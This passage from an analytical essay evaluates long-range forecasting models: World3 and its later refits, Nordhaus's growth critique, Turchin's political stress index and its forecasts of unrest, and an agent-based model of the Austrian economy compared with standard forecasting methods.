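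Branderhorst's thesis repeated the exercise with the 2004 version of World3. She published the results in 2021 as *Update to limits to growth*, under the name Gaya Herrington. She added a fourth scenario, "business as usual 2", which assumes twice the resources and ends in collapse from pollution. For each of ten variables, she checked how far each scenario was from the latest data, whether it was changing at the right speed, and how large its typical error had been.

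Comprehensive technology was the closest fit, or tied for closest, on seven variables. Business as usual 2 was closest on six, business as usual on four and the stabilized world on three. Welfare declines moderately under comprehensive technology but collapses under business as usual 2. These two scenarios hardly differ before 2020, so data from before then cannot show which one the world is following. Herrington acknowledges this and warns that a few more years of data could reverse her ranking.

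In the resource example, use can grow by 4% a year with either a 250-year or a 500-year supply until the smaller supply begins to run short. Fifty years of figures on use would therefore be the same in both cases.

Herrington is too generous in calling the overall match "a testament to the accuracy of World3". The levels were mostly within 20% of the data, but the directions were often wrong, which matters in a model whose main conclusion is that trends will reverse. All four scenarios had the death rate rising by then, but it wasn't rising, and food per person was higher than in any of them.

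A simple baseline also predicts the level of population well. In 1970 the world had about 3.7 billion people and was adding about 75 million a year. Assuming the same increase every year gives a forecast of 7.45 billion people for 2020, about 5% too few. The three best scenarios in Herrington's check were 5 or 6% too low, although the modellers had recalibrated World3 in the early 1990s. The close fit for population is therefore little evidence for World3's feedback loops and limits.

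### Refitting the model

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues went further by adjusting 35 of the model's parameters to match the data. These included the initial stock of resources and the time pollution takes to cause harm. A program tried many values of one parameter, kept the value with the smallest total error, and moved on to the next. It repeated the whole list until the error stopped falling.

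For each of eight data series, Nebel and colleagues measured the model's typical error (the root mean square) and divided it by the average of the data. They then averaged the eight results to get the total, giving less weight to the series they trusted less.

| Data series | Error in business as usual | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | 0.806 | 0.474 |
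| Food per person | 1.059 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.337 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.703 | 0.757 |
| Services per person | 0.929 | 0.619 |
| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.462 | 0.343 |
| Weighted total | 0.3318 | 0.2719 |

The total error fell by 18%, but the fit got worse for food, resources and human welfare, where the error doubled. Most of the gain came from industrial output, pollution and services, which Nebel and colleagues could measure only through stand-ins. For example, they used carbon dioxide concentration for all pollution and an education index for all services.

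The errors are also hard to compare because Nebel and colleagues used numbers of people for population but yearly rates of change for food. The population error of 0.018 means a typical miss of about 2%. The refitted model's food error was 1.108, which is worse than the 1 that a forecast of no growth would have scored if food per person had grown at a steady rate.

The program kept only changes that reduced the total error, so the error could not rise, whether or not World3 describes the world correctly. The lower total is therefore not evidence that the model can forecast. An out-of-sample test would have required fitting the parameters to data up to a year such as 2000, then measuring the model's error on later years.

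Some of the new values suggest that the program matched the data at the expense of realism. It raised the share of working-age people in the labour force from 75% to 102%. It also cut the time needed to develop land for cities and industry from ten years to about six months, and lengthened the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116.

Other parameters fitted about as well as the new ones. When Nebel and colleagues started the search from a different stock of resources, they ended with a different stock and a similar total error. The difference matters because depletion causes the collapse in their run, so the size of the stock largely determines when the collapse happens.

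All of Nebel and colleagues' versions of World3 still overshoot and collapse, and they take this as a sign that the result is robust. But they also write that the model's relationships hold only while the curves are rising, since people would reorganise society in a collapse. The scenarios differ mainly after the curves stop rising, where Nebel and colleagues trust the model least.

### Nordhaus on prices and progress

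The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's model in 1973 as "measurement without data". Bardi retells the dispute in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018). Nordhaus plotted countries' birth rates against their income and showed that one of Forrester's equations gave a very different curve. Forrester replied that Nordhaus had held food, crowding and pollution constant, although they change with income in the real data. When Forrester ran the whole model, the curve had roughly the right shape.

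Forrester was right about that graph, and his reply illustrates his point that a feedback model cannot be judged one equation at a time. But getting the birth rate roughly right does not show that the model's limits are realistic, which is what Nordhaus mainly doubted.

Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, made the case more carefully, after the team had published an updated version. He wrote a much simpler growth model in which land is fixed and resources run down. In this model, output per person can keep growing if

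*h* > (1 − *ω* − *δ*)*n* + *λμ*.

Here *h* is the yearly improvement in technology, *n* is population growth, and *μ* is the share of the remaining resources that people use each year. The other three numbers measure how strongly output depends on labour (*ω*), capital (*δ*) and resources (*λ*). If *λ* is 0.1, for example, using 1% less of the resources lowers output by 0.1%.

Nordhaus set *ω* to 0.6, *δ* to 0.2 and *λ* to 0.1, with population growth of 1% and *μ* at 0.5%. With these values, technology has to improve by only 0.25% a year to keep living standards from falling, and in rich countries it had historically improved by 1 to 2% a year. Living standards in this model fall by about 0.3% a year if technology doesn't improve, and rise by about 0.9% a year if it improves by 1% a year. World3 includes no continuing technological improvement, so Nordhaus was not surprised that it always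 declined when its builders changed other things.

Nordhaus's result also depends on an assumption, built into his formula, that labour and machines can replace natural resources without limit. If every unit of output needs some minimum amount of a resource, and technology never lowers that minimum, output must eventually fall along with the resource. Nordhaus acknowledges this and concludes that theory cannot settle the matter. Settling it requires measuring how easily people can substitute one input for another and how fast technology improves.

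The usual reason to expect substitution is that scarcity raises prices, as in Hayek's example of tin. Higher prices also pay for exploration and better mining. World3 has no price mechanism, although its extraction costs do rise as resources run down.

Defenders reply that pollution causes collapse even in some runs that assume almost unlimited resources. This is their best answer, since air pollution has no price unless a government imposes one. Nordhaus agreed that markets would not solve such problems by themselves. Herrington adds that governments have not imposed the higher taxes on scarce resources that the economist Robert Solow expected, and still subsidise fossil fuels heavily. That is a good point about pollution, but manufacturers will look for a substitute for expensive tin even without a tax.

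The price record up to 1989 mostly supported Nordhaus. Measured against wages, coal and oil prices in the United States fell by a factor of five to six and a half between 1880 and 1970. The prices of copper, iron ore, lead and zinc fell by about 2% a year over the century. But most of these declines stopped around 1970, and timber had become more expensive. Falling prices also show only that a resource has not been scarce so far. Nordhaus acknowledged that a price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it.

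He also estimated that limited resources, pollution and global warming together would make world output in 2050 about 19% lower than it would otherwise be, or about 0.3 percentage points less growth a year. That is a large loss, but people could still become much richer.

Nordhaus also objected that nobody fully understood how such a complicated model behaved. He showed that even a model with just a production rule and a birth rule can grow steadily, oscillate or become chaotic, depending on its parameter values. Turner later found that changing World3's parameters can shift the timing a good deal but does not remove the overshoot. This answers the worry about chaos fairly well, but not the objection about technology, because none of those changes adds steady technological progress.

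### The predicted peaks and what happened

The dates of the turning points projected by several versions of the model have now passed. In the basic run of Forrester's 1971 model, the population stops growing by 2020. Nordhaus reports that in the 1992 update, food per person peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40% over three decades, and industrial output per person peaks around 2010.

In the refitted model of Nebel and colleagues, industrial output was at its peak in 2023, when they published, and resource depletion causes a general collapse between 2024 and 2030. They warn that the date of the peak is unreliable, but they point to early signs in the data, such as a fall in the United Nations' human development index after 2019 and a rise in the world death rate in 2020. Both changes were largely effects of the pandemic and have since reversed.

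| Version | Turning point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 1971 | Population stops growing by 2020 | Still growing by about 70 million a year |
| 1992 update | Food per person falls by 40% after 1994 | Higher than in 1994 |
| 1992 update | Industrial output per person peaks around 2010 | Still rising in 2023 |
| Nebel and colleagues | Industrial output collapses from about 2024 | Still growing in 2025 |
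| Nebel and colleagues | Food production peaks at about the same time | Record cereal harvest in 2025 |
| Nebel and colleagues | Population falls a few years later | Too early to tell |

According to United Nations figures, manufacturing output per person rose from about 1,650 dollars in 2015 to just over 1,900 in 2023, adjusted for inflation. The 2025 cereal harvest was about 3 billion tonnes, roughly 5% more than the year before, while the population grew by less than 1%. These figures don't rule out a collapse before 2030, but the decline in industry should already have been visible.

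Warm, who takes the model's warning seriously, reached the same conclusion about industry. He ran the model with the parameters of Nebel and colleagues and got a slump in 2025 or earlier, which had not happened. He suspected that the pandemic had distorted their data, so he changed one parameter, the initial stock of resources, until the model's industrial output matched the world's production of motor vehicles. This raised the stock from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes and moved the peak in output to about the present.

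Vehicles are a poor stand-in for all industry, because their production first peaked in 2017 while total industrial output kept growing. Warm also admits that three resource stocks fit the vehicle data about equally well, and that only production in 2026 to 2028 will show which fits best. If modellers enlarge the stock whenever a predicted collapse fails to arrive, the model can never be shown to be wrong.

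The errors also all lie in the same direction. In every case where the predicted date has passed, growth has lasted longer in the real world than in the model. Meadows and colleagues wrote in 1972 that the opposite was likely, because they had made optimistic guesses wherever they were in doubt. Steady technical progress, which Nordhaus said was missing from the model, is the most obvious explanation for the errors.

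*The Limits to Growth* may still turn out to be right that population growth ends this century, though perhaps for a different reason. In its standard run, the population falls because hunger and poor health care raise the death rate. United Nations demographers expect the population to peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion, mainly because people are choosing to have fewer children.

The pollution scenario, business as usual 2, has hardly been tested. By Warm's reading, industrial output in the 2004 version of the scenario does not peak until about 2035, so the continued growth of actual industrial output today fits the scenario and Nordhaus's view equally well.

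## Turchin's 2010 forecast of political instability

Turchin's best-known forecast had a deadline, whereas the builders of World3 left its dates so vague that people still argue about whether its main warning has failed. In early 2010 the journal *Nature* asked scientists and policymakers where their fields would be in ten years. Turchin replied that western Europe and the United States would probably see "growing instability" over the next decade.

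The forecast came from cliodynamics, whose researchers test mathematical models against databases of historical evidence. In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) recalls that whenever he spoke about past societies, someone asked where we are in the cycle now. He began collecting American data in about 2006 and had a working model by 2010. *Nature* had room for only a short note, so he published the equations and data three years later. The objection Popper would have raised, that nobody can predict what people will discover, matters less for a ten-year forecast than for one about the next century, because public debt, relative wages and the number of people in their twenties usually change slowly.

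### Slow pressures and sudden triggers

The forecast rests on structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed in 1991 to explain revolutions such as the English Civil War. The theory divides a society into the general population, the elites and the state. According to the theory, the population of seventeenth-century England grew until there were more workers than jobs. Wages fell, which made employers richer and allowed more families to rise into the elite. Too many people then competed for a limited number of elite positions, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. Some of the losers turned against a government that was running out of money.

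These pressures build up over decades, but a revolution also needs a trigger, which may be impossible to predict. Turchin (2020) gives the example of George Floyd, whose killing by a Minneapolis police officer set off protests across the United States. American police had already killed about 400 people in the first five months of 2020, and nobody could have known which death would lead to mass protests.

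The distinction between pressure and triggers is sensible, but it makes a failed forecast easy to excuse. If pressure is high and nothing happens, a defender can say the trigger has not come yet, though the ten-year deadline limits this excuse.

In *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, Turchin (2013) explains that he kept the model small because large models require many arbitrary choices, and a small change in one number can then change the whole result. He also left out some of the feedback, including the way violence eventually changes a society so that the violence declines. The equations can therefore show pressure building up but not how a crisis ends.

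### How the index works

The model's output is the Political Stress Indicator, Ψ, which multiplies one factor for each part of society:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD.

| Factor | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) | (1/*w*) × *U* × *A* | Low relative wages, large cities, many people in their twenties |
| Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) | (1/*ε*) × (*e*/*s*) | Low elite incomes, many elites for each government job |
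| State fiscal distress (SFD) | (*Y*/*G*) × *D* | High public debt, distrust of government |

Here *w* is a worker's wage divided by output (GDP) per person, *U* is the share of people who live in cities, and *A* is the share aged 20 to 29. In the second factor, *ε* is the average elite income divided by GDP per person, *e* is the share of the population that belongs to the elite, and *s* is the number of government employees per person. In the third, *Y* is the national debt, *G* is GDP, and *D* is the share of people who distrust the government.

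For the United States, Turchin took wages from records of production workers' pay, and he took debt figures from the Treasury. He measured distrust as the share of people who told the Pew Research Center that they trust the government in Washington only some of the time or never. Pew first asked this question in 1958, so the index starts that year.

Ψ is the product of three factors, so moderate increases in each produce a large increase in Ψ. If each factor rises by 20%, Ψ rises by about 73%, since 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73, while an average of the three would rise by only 20%. Multiplying makes sense if a revolution needs angry crowds, frustrated elites and a weak state all at once. But Turchin assumes this rule rather than deriving it, so the size of a rise in Ψ means little by itself.

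Turchin had no direct count of elites, so he calculated their numbers from wages:

d*e*/d*t* = *μ*₀(*w*₀ − *w*)/*w*.

The left side is the yearly change in the elite share. If wages fall below *w*₀, employers keep more of what the economy produces, and more people rise into the elite than drop out of it. The number *μ*₀ sets the strength of this effect. Turchin set *w*₀ to 1 and *μ*₀ to 0.1 for the twentieth century. With these values, if *w* is 0.8, *e* grows by 0.1 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.025 a year.

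Elite income comes from a second equation:

*ε* = (1 − *λw*)/*e*.

Here *λ* is the share of the population that works, which is about one half. Workers receive *λw* of the economy's output, and the elites divide the rest. Putting this into the formula for EMP gives

EMP = *e*²/[*s*(1 − *λw*)].

The elite share is now squared, so tripling it makes EMP roughly nine times as large. Turchin calculated that the American elite share roughly tripled after 1980. The steep rise in Ψ therefore depends heavily on the elite share, which is the only quantity he did not measure.

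Turchin did compare the calculated threefold rise with other data. Between 1983 and 2007, the share of American households worth more than $1 million rose from 2.9% to 6.3%, about 2.2 times, and the share worth more than $5 million rose from 0.29% to 1.26%, about 4.3 times. The calculated rise falls between the two. However, the thresholds were fixed in 1995 dollars, so more households would have crossed them even if everyone had got richer at the same rate.

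Turchin also notes that the number of candidates for the House of Representatives grew by 54% between 2000 and 2010, from 1,233 to 1,897. Most of that growth came in the 2010 election, since there were only 1,377 candidates in 2008, and the number fell again in 2012. A rise concentrated in one election is weak evidence of a trend that was supposed to have been under way for 30 years.

The resulting index began to rise after 1980 and climbed very fast after 2000. Turchin expected it to keep rising until 2020, because demand for labour was stagnating and the number of Americans in their twenties would not peak until 2017 or 2018.

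### Unrest before and after 2010

Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast in 2020 using counts of anti-government demonstrations and riots from the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which covers political events in more than 200 countries. An anti-government demonstration is a peaceful gathering of at least 100 people whose main purpose is to oppose the government or its policies, unless it is mainly anti-foreign. A riot is a violent demonstration or clash of more than 100 people.

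In the United States, both counts peaked in the late 1960s and then stayed low until 2010. British unrest peaked in the early 1980s and also fell to very low levels. After 2010, the yearly number of events rose about tenfold in both countries. Turchin and Korotayev finished their analysis in January 2020 using data through 2018, so neither the pandemic nor the George Floyd protests contributed to this result.

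The new unrest was mostly peaceful. In the United States, demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated the peak of the 1960s. This unrest still counts as "growing instability", but Goldstone designed the index to explain revolutions and civil wars, which are much more severe than peaceful demonstrations.

The counts also have gaps. A reader of Turchin's blog asked why the American line was flat around 2003, when huge crowds marched against the invasion of Iraq. The reader suggested that a few enormous marches count for less than many small ones, as they do in any count of events. Newspaper archives can also miss events, or include more of them when reporting changes. Turchin and Korotayev compared the archive with a second American database and found similar broad trends, but that comparison ends in 2010, so it does not cover the decade they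 were testing.

I doubt that counting problems explain the whole increase. The 2010s brought Occupy Wall Street, the Black Lives Matter protests and the Women's March in the United States, and mass protests against austerity in Spain. The direction of the forecast was right, but the tenfold figure is less certain, especially since the counts started so low.

### How much the success counts for

The forecast was published in advance, which is its greatest strength, but it is less clear what it was based on. Davies (2023), in *Peter Turchin's empty prophecies*, quotes a sentence from the *Nature* note saying that instability spiked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which suggested another spike around 2020. Adding 50 years to 1970 gives the same forecast without the index. Turchin and Korotayev say that the forecast came from the index alone and that forecasters should not count the years since the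 last outbreak, but they also mention that the 50-year cycle pointed the same way. That cycle is unreliable, since by their account the peak expected around 1820 never came.

Britain is a weaker case than the United States because nobody had built a British version of the model in 2010. *Modelling Social Pressures* (Ortmans et al., 2017) applied the formula to Britain. Turchin and Korotayev count this as a second model that predicted correctly, but much of the rise had already happened by 2017.

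Turchin's note said that instability would rise but not by how much, so almost any clear increase would have counted as a success. Journalists later made the forecast sound more exact. Chan (2020), in the *Time* article *This Researcher Predicted 2020 Would Be Mayhem*, wrote that Turchin had forecast unrest for 2020 itself, while Turchin and Korotayev say that he meant the whole decade. The date did come from Turchin, who had elsewhere given 2020 as an approximate peak.

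Turchin and Korotayev scored the forecast themselves and did not compare it with a baseline. Their main defence is that the forecast went against the trend. Unrest had been falling for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and the psychologist Steven Pinker was about to publish a bestselling book on the decline of violence.

This is a good reply, but how much it adds depends on how likely unrest was to rise if the theory is wrong. For example, a reader might give the theory a 20% chance of being right, and think that unrest had a 90% chance of rising if it is right. If unrest had a 50% chance of rising if the theory is wrong, the success should raise the reader's confidence in the theory from 20% to 31%. If that chance was only 25%, confidence should rise to 47%.

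How much Turchin's success counts for depends on how surprising a rise in unrest was in 2010. Davies thinks it was not surprising at all and that Turchin "lucked out", because the United States was already under strain from the 2008 financial crisis and growing political division. In 2016, the economists Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch showed that street protests have typically become more common after financial crises. Predicting more unrest after a crash would therefore have been a better baseline than continuing the trend, and it gives the same forecast as Turchin's index. Unrest also has little room to fall when it is close to zero.

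Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain, although no one had built a full model for any of them. Defenders can attribute this to similar pressures in those countries, but the financial crisis also hit all of these countries at the same time, and protesters could watch and copy one another online. Five countries moving together may therefore be little more evidence than one, and Turchin and Korotayev admit that countries in a closely connected world are not independent tests.

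Historians' objections are more general. Bret Devereaux wrote in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021) that cliodynamics takes the worst of data-driven political science and discards most of its virtues. Thin or unreliable evidence is a serious problem for models of ancient societies, but less so for models of American wages and debt since 1958. Scheidel, also a historian, used citation counts in *Toward a New Universal History* (2026) to show that academic historians largely ignore such work, which helps explain why so few outsiders have checked the forecast.

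### Testing the index on Poland

Stachowiak and Pasek (2024) made the most detailed outside check in *Political Stress Index of Poland*. They accept that Turchin's American forecast was correct but found serious problems when they applied his equations to Poland.

Poland's statistics office publishes the number and pay of people in each occupation, so Stachowiak and Pasek could compare real elites with calculated ones. They counted managers, doctors, lawyers and professors as elites, plus a tenth of the people in some other professions. The elite equation's results were very different. When they started it with 10% of the population in the elite in 1990, the share fell to 2% by 2020. When they started it in 1950, the share reached 93% in the 1990s. Other starting values produced negative numbers of elites.

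The equation does not keep the elite share between 0 and 100%. It also makes the share drift upward when wages fluctuate, even if their average stays at *w*₀. Suppose wages alternate between 0.8 and 1.2, averaging *w*₀. The elite share grows by 2.5 percentage points in a low-wage year but shrinks by only about 1.7 points in a high-wage year, because the equation divides by a larger wage. The share therefore rises by about 0.8 points every two years. Stachowiak and Pasek suggest multiplying the right-hand side by *e*(1 − *e*), which slows growth as the share nears either limit.

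Even if only relative changes in the index matter and its units do not, as Turchin can reply, those changes depend on *μ*₀. He used 0.002 in his model of the years before the American Civil War and 0.1 for the twentieth century, and nobody knows which value is right. In one of Stachowiak and Pasek's comparisons, this 50-fold difference determined whether the elite grew by 3% or by 300% over the same 25 years.

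Even so, the index matched the largest upheaval in modern Polish history, rising enormously between 1970 and 1990 and peaking around the fall of communism. Over the whole study period, which began in 1950, public debt grew roughly tenfold relative to the economy, while the calculated elite factor grew almost 200-fold. The match thus came largely from calculated growth in an elite that did not exist. Stachowiak and Pasek propose that *e* really measures resentment, which accumulates while wages lag behind the economy. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result, so it needs testing on another country.

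For recent decades, the index did not indicate a coming revolt. The version based on real elites fell slightly after 2010, while Polish politics became more divided and large crowds protested against abortion restrictions. None of this came close to a revolution, so the index was correct in not predicting a violent upheaval. But if we judge it by demonstrations, as Turchin and Korotayev did for the United States, it moved in the wrong direction.

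One likely reason is emigration. After Poland joined the European Union in 2004, the share of emigrants who were in their twenties rose from about 20% to more than 40%. Young Poles who were unhappy with their prospects could leave instead of rebelling, and the index has no term for emigration.

### The 2017 forecast and the years since

In January 2017 several people challenged Turchin to give numbers. He answered in *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s* that the United States should see more than 100 deadly political events and more than five deaths per million people over five years. He wrote that if violence did not pass these thresholds by 2025, the theory was wrong.

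Turchin based the thresholds on a database of 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and similar events, which he had described in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (Turchin, 2012). The forecast that uses these thresholds is much better than the one in *Nature* because it includes amounts, a deadline and a scoring rule. In *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, Turchin (2026) calls such forecasts "a much harder test for a theory".

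Official figures suggest a mixed result. In a population of about 340 million, five deaths per million means 1,700 deaths. The FBI counted about 180 active-shooter attacks from 2021 to 2024, with about 330 deaths. Many of these attackers had no clear political motive, but one reader of Turchin's post noted that most of the recent events in Turchin's database were such rampages. If these attacks count as political violence, the number of deadly events may well have passed 100. The number of deaths almost certainly fell far short of 1,700, since other political violence did not kill well over a thousand more people.

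Turchin had warned in 2017 that better medical care now saves many people who would once have died, and that a single large attack can distort the death rate. But even twice as many deaths would have left the total well below 1,700, so by his own rule the theory failed at least half of this test.

Less exact evidence supports his general expectation that unrest would continue. A crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, and Britain and France had serious riots in the following years. Researchers at Princeton's school of public affairs found a serious escalation in the United States in 2025, with high-profile assassinations and a sharp rise in threats against officials (Princeton SPIA, 2026). The Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?* cites Turchin's database as showing that assassinations were already increasing before the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk that September.

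But the result depends on the measure. Charts from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, show that reported hate crimes rose between 2021 and 2024 while homicides fell sharply. Turchin reasonably regards ordinary crime as a separate process from political violence, but these opposite trends show why a forecaster should choose the measure beforehand, as he did in 2017.

### Other ways to forecast conflict

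Turchin and Hoyer (2023) are too harsh on the alternatives when they claim, in *Empirically Testing and Refining Structural Demographic Theory*, that attempts to predict rebellions and civil wars from large amounts of data without a theory have failed. In 2010 Goldstone himself led the publication of a global model built for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government. The model used only a few variables, mainly the type of political regime, but also infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and discrimination by the state. Two years ahead, it distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with more than 80% accuracy.

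Because such crises are rare, most warnings from a model with 80% accuracy would be false alarms. If 3 of 150 countries will have a crisis, and the model correctly classifies 80% of those countries and 80% of the rest, it will probably catch two or three of the crises but also give about 29 false alarms. Only about one warning in 13 will be right. A model that always predicted peace would be 98% accurate but would miss every crisis.

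The political scientists Drew Bowlsby, Erica Chenoweth and colleagues later found that the model had performed best from 1995 to 2004, the years Goldstone's team had used for their out-of-sample test, and relatively poorly afterwards. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time. Allen warned modellers about this kind of change, and it could affect Turchin's index too.

ViEWS, a system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, has a more demanding routine. Every month it publishes forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, by country and, within Africa and the Middle East, by small area. Its organisers also hold contests in which teams submit forecasts for future months, and they score the entries against simple baselines. A forecast of no change is hard to beat, because most peaceful countries stay peaceful and most wars continue. Sudden outbreaks in peaceful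 countries are much harder to predict.

ViEWS mainly forecasts deaths in wars over months, while the 2010 forecast concerned unrest in rich democracies over a decade. ViEWS also produces thousands of forecasts that anyone can score, whereas the 2010 forecast produced essentially one result. Turchin could build a comparable record by publishing the index for many countries and scoring it every few years. He and Hoyer have asked other researchers to apply the theory to as many societies as possible, and they expect it to "fail in many ways".

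## Forecasting national economies with equations and with simulated agents

Forecasts of economic growth have a long record, unlike forecasts of unrest. Statistical offices measure growth every quarter, and banks, governments and international organisations have published forecasts of it for decades. Economists can therefore test a simulation and other forecasting methods on the same data.

### The standard methods

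The simplest rival is the AR(1) model. Applied to growth, it has the form

next quarter's growth = *a* + *b* × this quarter's growth,

where economists estimate *a* and *b* from past data. Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, so that growth averages 0.4% a quarter. After a quarter in which output shrank by 1%, the model forecasts −0.3%, then 0.05%, then about 0.2%, halving the distance to the average each time. It can forecast that a slump will fade, but it cannot forecast a slump while growth is normal.

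A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several series together, such as output, exports and inflation. With eight series, each forecast uses the latest values of all eight plus a constant, so economists must estimate 72 numbers. A VAR can capture that exports usually fall before output does, but with little data it will also fit coincidences. A vector error correction model (VECM) adds long-run relationships. For example, if exports and imports have usually stayed close together, a VECM forecasts that a large gap between them will narrow.

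Central banks' DSGE models start from economic theory. In these models, the economy departs from its equilibrium path only because of shocks, such as a sudden change in technology or government spending. Since nobody knows next year's shocks, the forecast describes how the economy returns to that path. According to studies that Jaraiz cites, DSGE models have been no more accurate than simple statistical models when forecasting more than one quarter ahead.

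### The official record

Official forecasters combine such models with their own judgement. Jaraiz also cites estimates that growth forecasts for the following year miss by about 1.3 percentage points on average at the International Monetary Fund, 1.5 at the OECD and 1.0 for the average of private forecasters. Judging these errors requires a baseline. A comparison is possible for Austria, because Jaraiz collected the forecasts that seven institutions published each autumn for the following year. The table's figures are percentages, except in the last column, which gives the average miss in percentage points.

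| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual growth | 2.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 | |
| Average of seven forecasts | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.54 |
| Same growth as last year | 1.8 | 2.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| Always 2% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.84 |

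The institutions clearly beat both baselines, so they had some skill. But none of them predicted that output would fall in 2013, the only year it did. They forecast growth of between 0.8% and 1.2% for that year.

Forecasters usually miss recessions. In 2018 the economists Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The average private forecast had predicted only five of them by April of the preceding year. *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* (Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti, 2025) cites the economist Michael Wickens, who found that theory-based DSGE models, statistical models and official forecasts all missed the financial-crisis recession that began in 2007 and remained inaccurate once it was under way.

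The economists Andrew Haldane and Arthur Turrell argue that costly financial crises are unforecastable almost by definition, because governments would prevent any crisis they could see coming. This can explain only part of forecasters' poor record, since governments cannot prevent every recession they expect. It also does not explain why forecasts stayed poor after the recession had started.

### A simulated Austria

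In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) describe what they believe is the first agent-based model that can compete with standard methods for forecasting a whole economy. The model has an agent for each of Austria's roughly 8.8 million people and more than half a million businesses.

Before each forecast, the team sets the model up to match Austria in a particular quarter. The census gives the number of people in and out of the workforce, and business statistics give the number of firms in each of 62 industries. Input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, determine how much labour, machinery and material a firm needs for each unit of output. National accounts and government statistics provide average tax rates and spending habits. At the end of 2010, for example, simulated households planned to spend 94% of their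 income on consumption.

The model then runs one quarter at a time:

1. All households and firms make the same forecast of national output and inflation, using AR(1) models that they re-estimate every quarter.
2. Each firm takes last quarter's demand for its product and adds the expected growth. A bakery with orders for 1,000 loaves that expects growth of 0.5% plans to bake 1,005.
3. Firms borrow from the country's single bank and hire or lay off workers. They choose from the applicants in random order.
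4. Firms produce what they planned, unless they run short of workers, materials or machines.
5. Households, firms, the government and foreign customers go shopping. Each buyer picks a seller at random, with better odds for large and cheap firms, and tries another if the first has sold out.
6. Everyone's accounts are brought up to date, and a new firm replaces each one that has gone bankrupt.

Exports, imports and government spending do not depend on the agents' decisions. Each follows its own AR(1) model, with random shocks.

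The first step largely determines how fast the simulated economy grows. Apart from a random shock, the agents expect that

log *Y*ᵉ = *α* log *Y* + *β*,

where *Y* is last quarter's output and *Y*ᵉ is the output they expect this quarter. Their estimates of *α* are close to 1. If *α* is exactly 1, everyone expects growth of *β*, so every firm raises production by that much. Output then does grow by *β*, unless firms run out of workers, machines or money. The agents' forecast fulfils itself, and the economy continues on roughly its recent path until a shock moves it.

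Because the shocks and the meetings between buyers and sellers are random, no two runs are the same. Poledna and colleagues ran the model 500 times from each of 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019. Each run covered up to 12 quarters, and they used the average of each set of runs as their forecast.

Many economists distrust agent-based models because, as Helbing said, a model with enough free parameters (numbers the modeller can choose) can match almost anything. The economist Christopher Sims called the choice of rules for imperfectly rational agents a "wilderness". Poledna and colleagues respond by taking nearly all their numbers from statistics and regulations instead of adjusting them until the results fit, and by testing the model on later data. This is a good answer for the numbers but a less complete one for the rules, because the team wrote the rules when most of the outcomes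 were already known.

### How the forecasts compared

The table gives each method's typical error (the root mean square), in per cent, in forecasting the level of Austrian output. The agent-based model's error is in the last column.

| Quarters ahead | AR(1) | VAR | VECM | DSGE | Agent-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
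| 4 | 1.26 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 2.12 | 4.06 | 1.34 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| 12 | 2.89 | 5.83 | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.97 |

The agent-based model forecast about as well as the AR(1) and DSGE models at every horizon, so it could compete with these standard methods, as Poledna and colleagues claim, but it did not beat them. Its error three years ahead was about half the VAR's, but the VAR was a weak benchmark. It had to estimate its 72 numbers from little more than 13 years of data at first, and the team notes that such models usually forecast poorly.

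The VECM had the smallest error at every horizon. One year ahead, its error was about 40% smaller than that of the agent-based model. Poledna and colleagues tested both models against the VAR but not against each other, so it is unclear how much of this gap is due to chance.

Luck matters because the 39 starting quarters do not provide 39 independent tests. Three-year forecasts that start one quarter apart cover almost the same events, and only about three fit into the decade without overlapping. This is why even halving the VAR's error was not statistically significant.

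The test also covers a fairly calm decade, beginning after the crash of 2008 and ending just before the pandemic, so it shows little about how well the model forecasts in a deep recession. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the team used later revisions of the figures and Austria's input–output tables appear four to five years late.

Poledna and colleagues also tested the models with the actual future values of exports, imports and government spending. The agent-based model's error fell from 1.33% to 0.76% one year ahead, and from 2.97% to 1.26% three years ahead. Some of this improvement follows arithmetically, because these quantities are components of output, but more than half of the three-year error came from quantities that the agents do not determine. An AR(1) model with the same information did nearly as well, with errors of 0.82% and 1.44%.

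### Whether the number of agents matters

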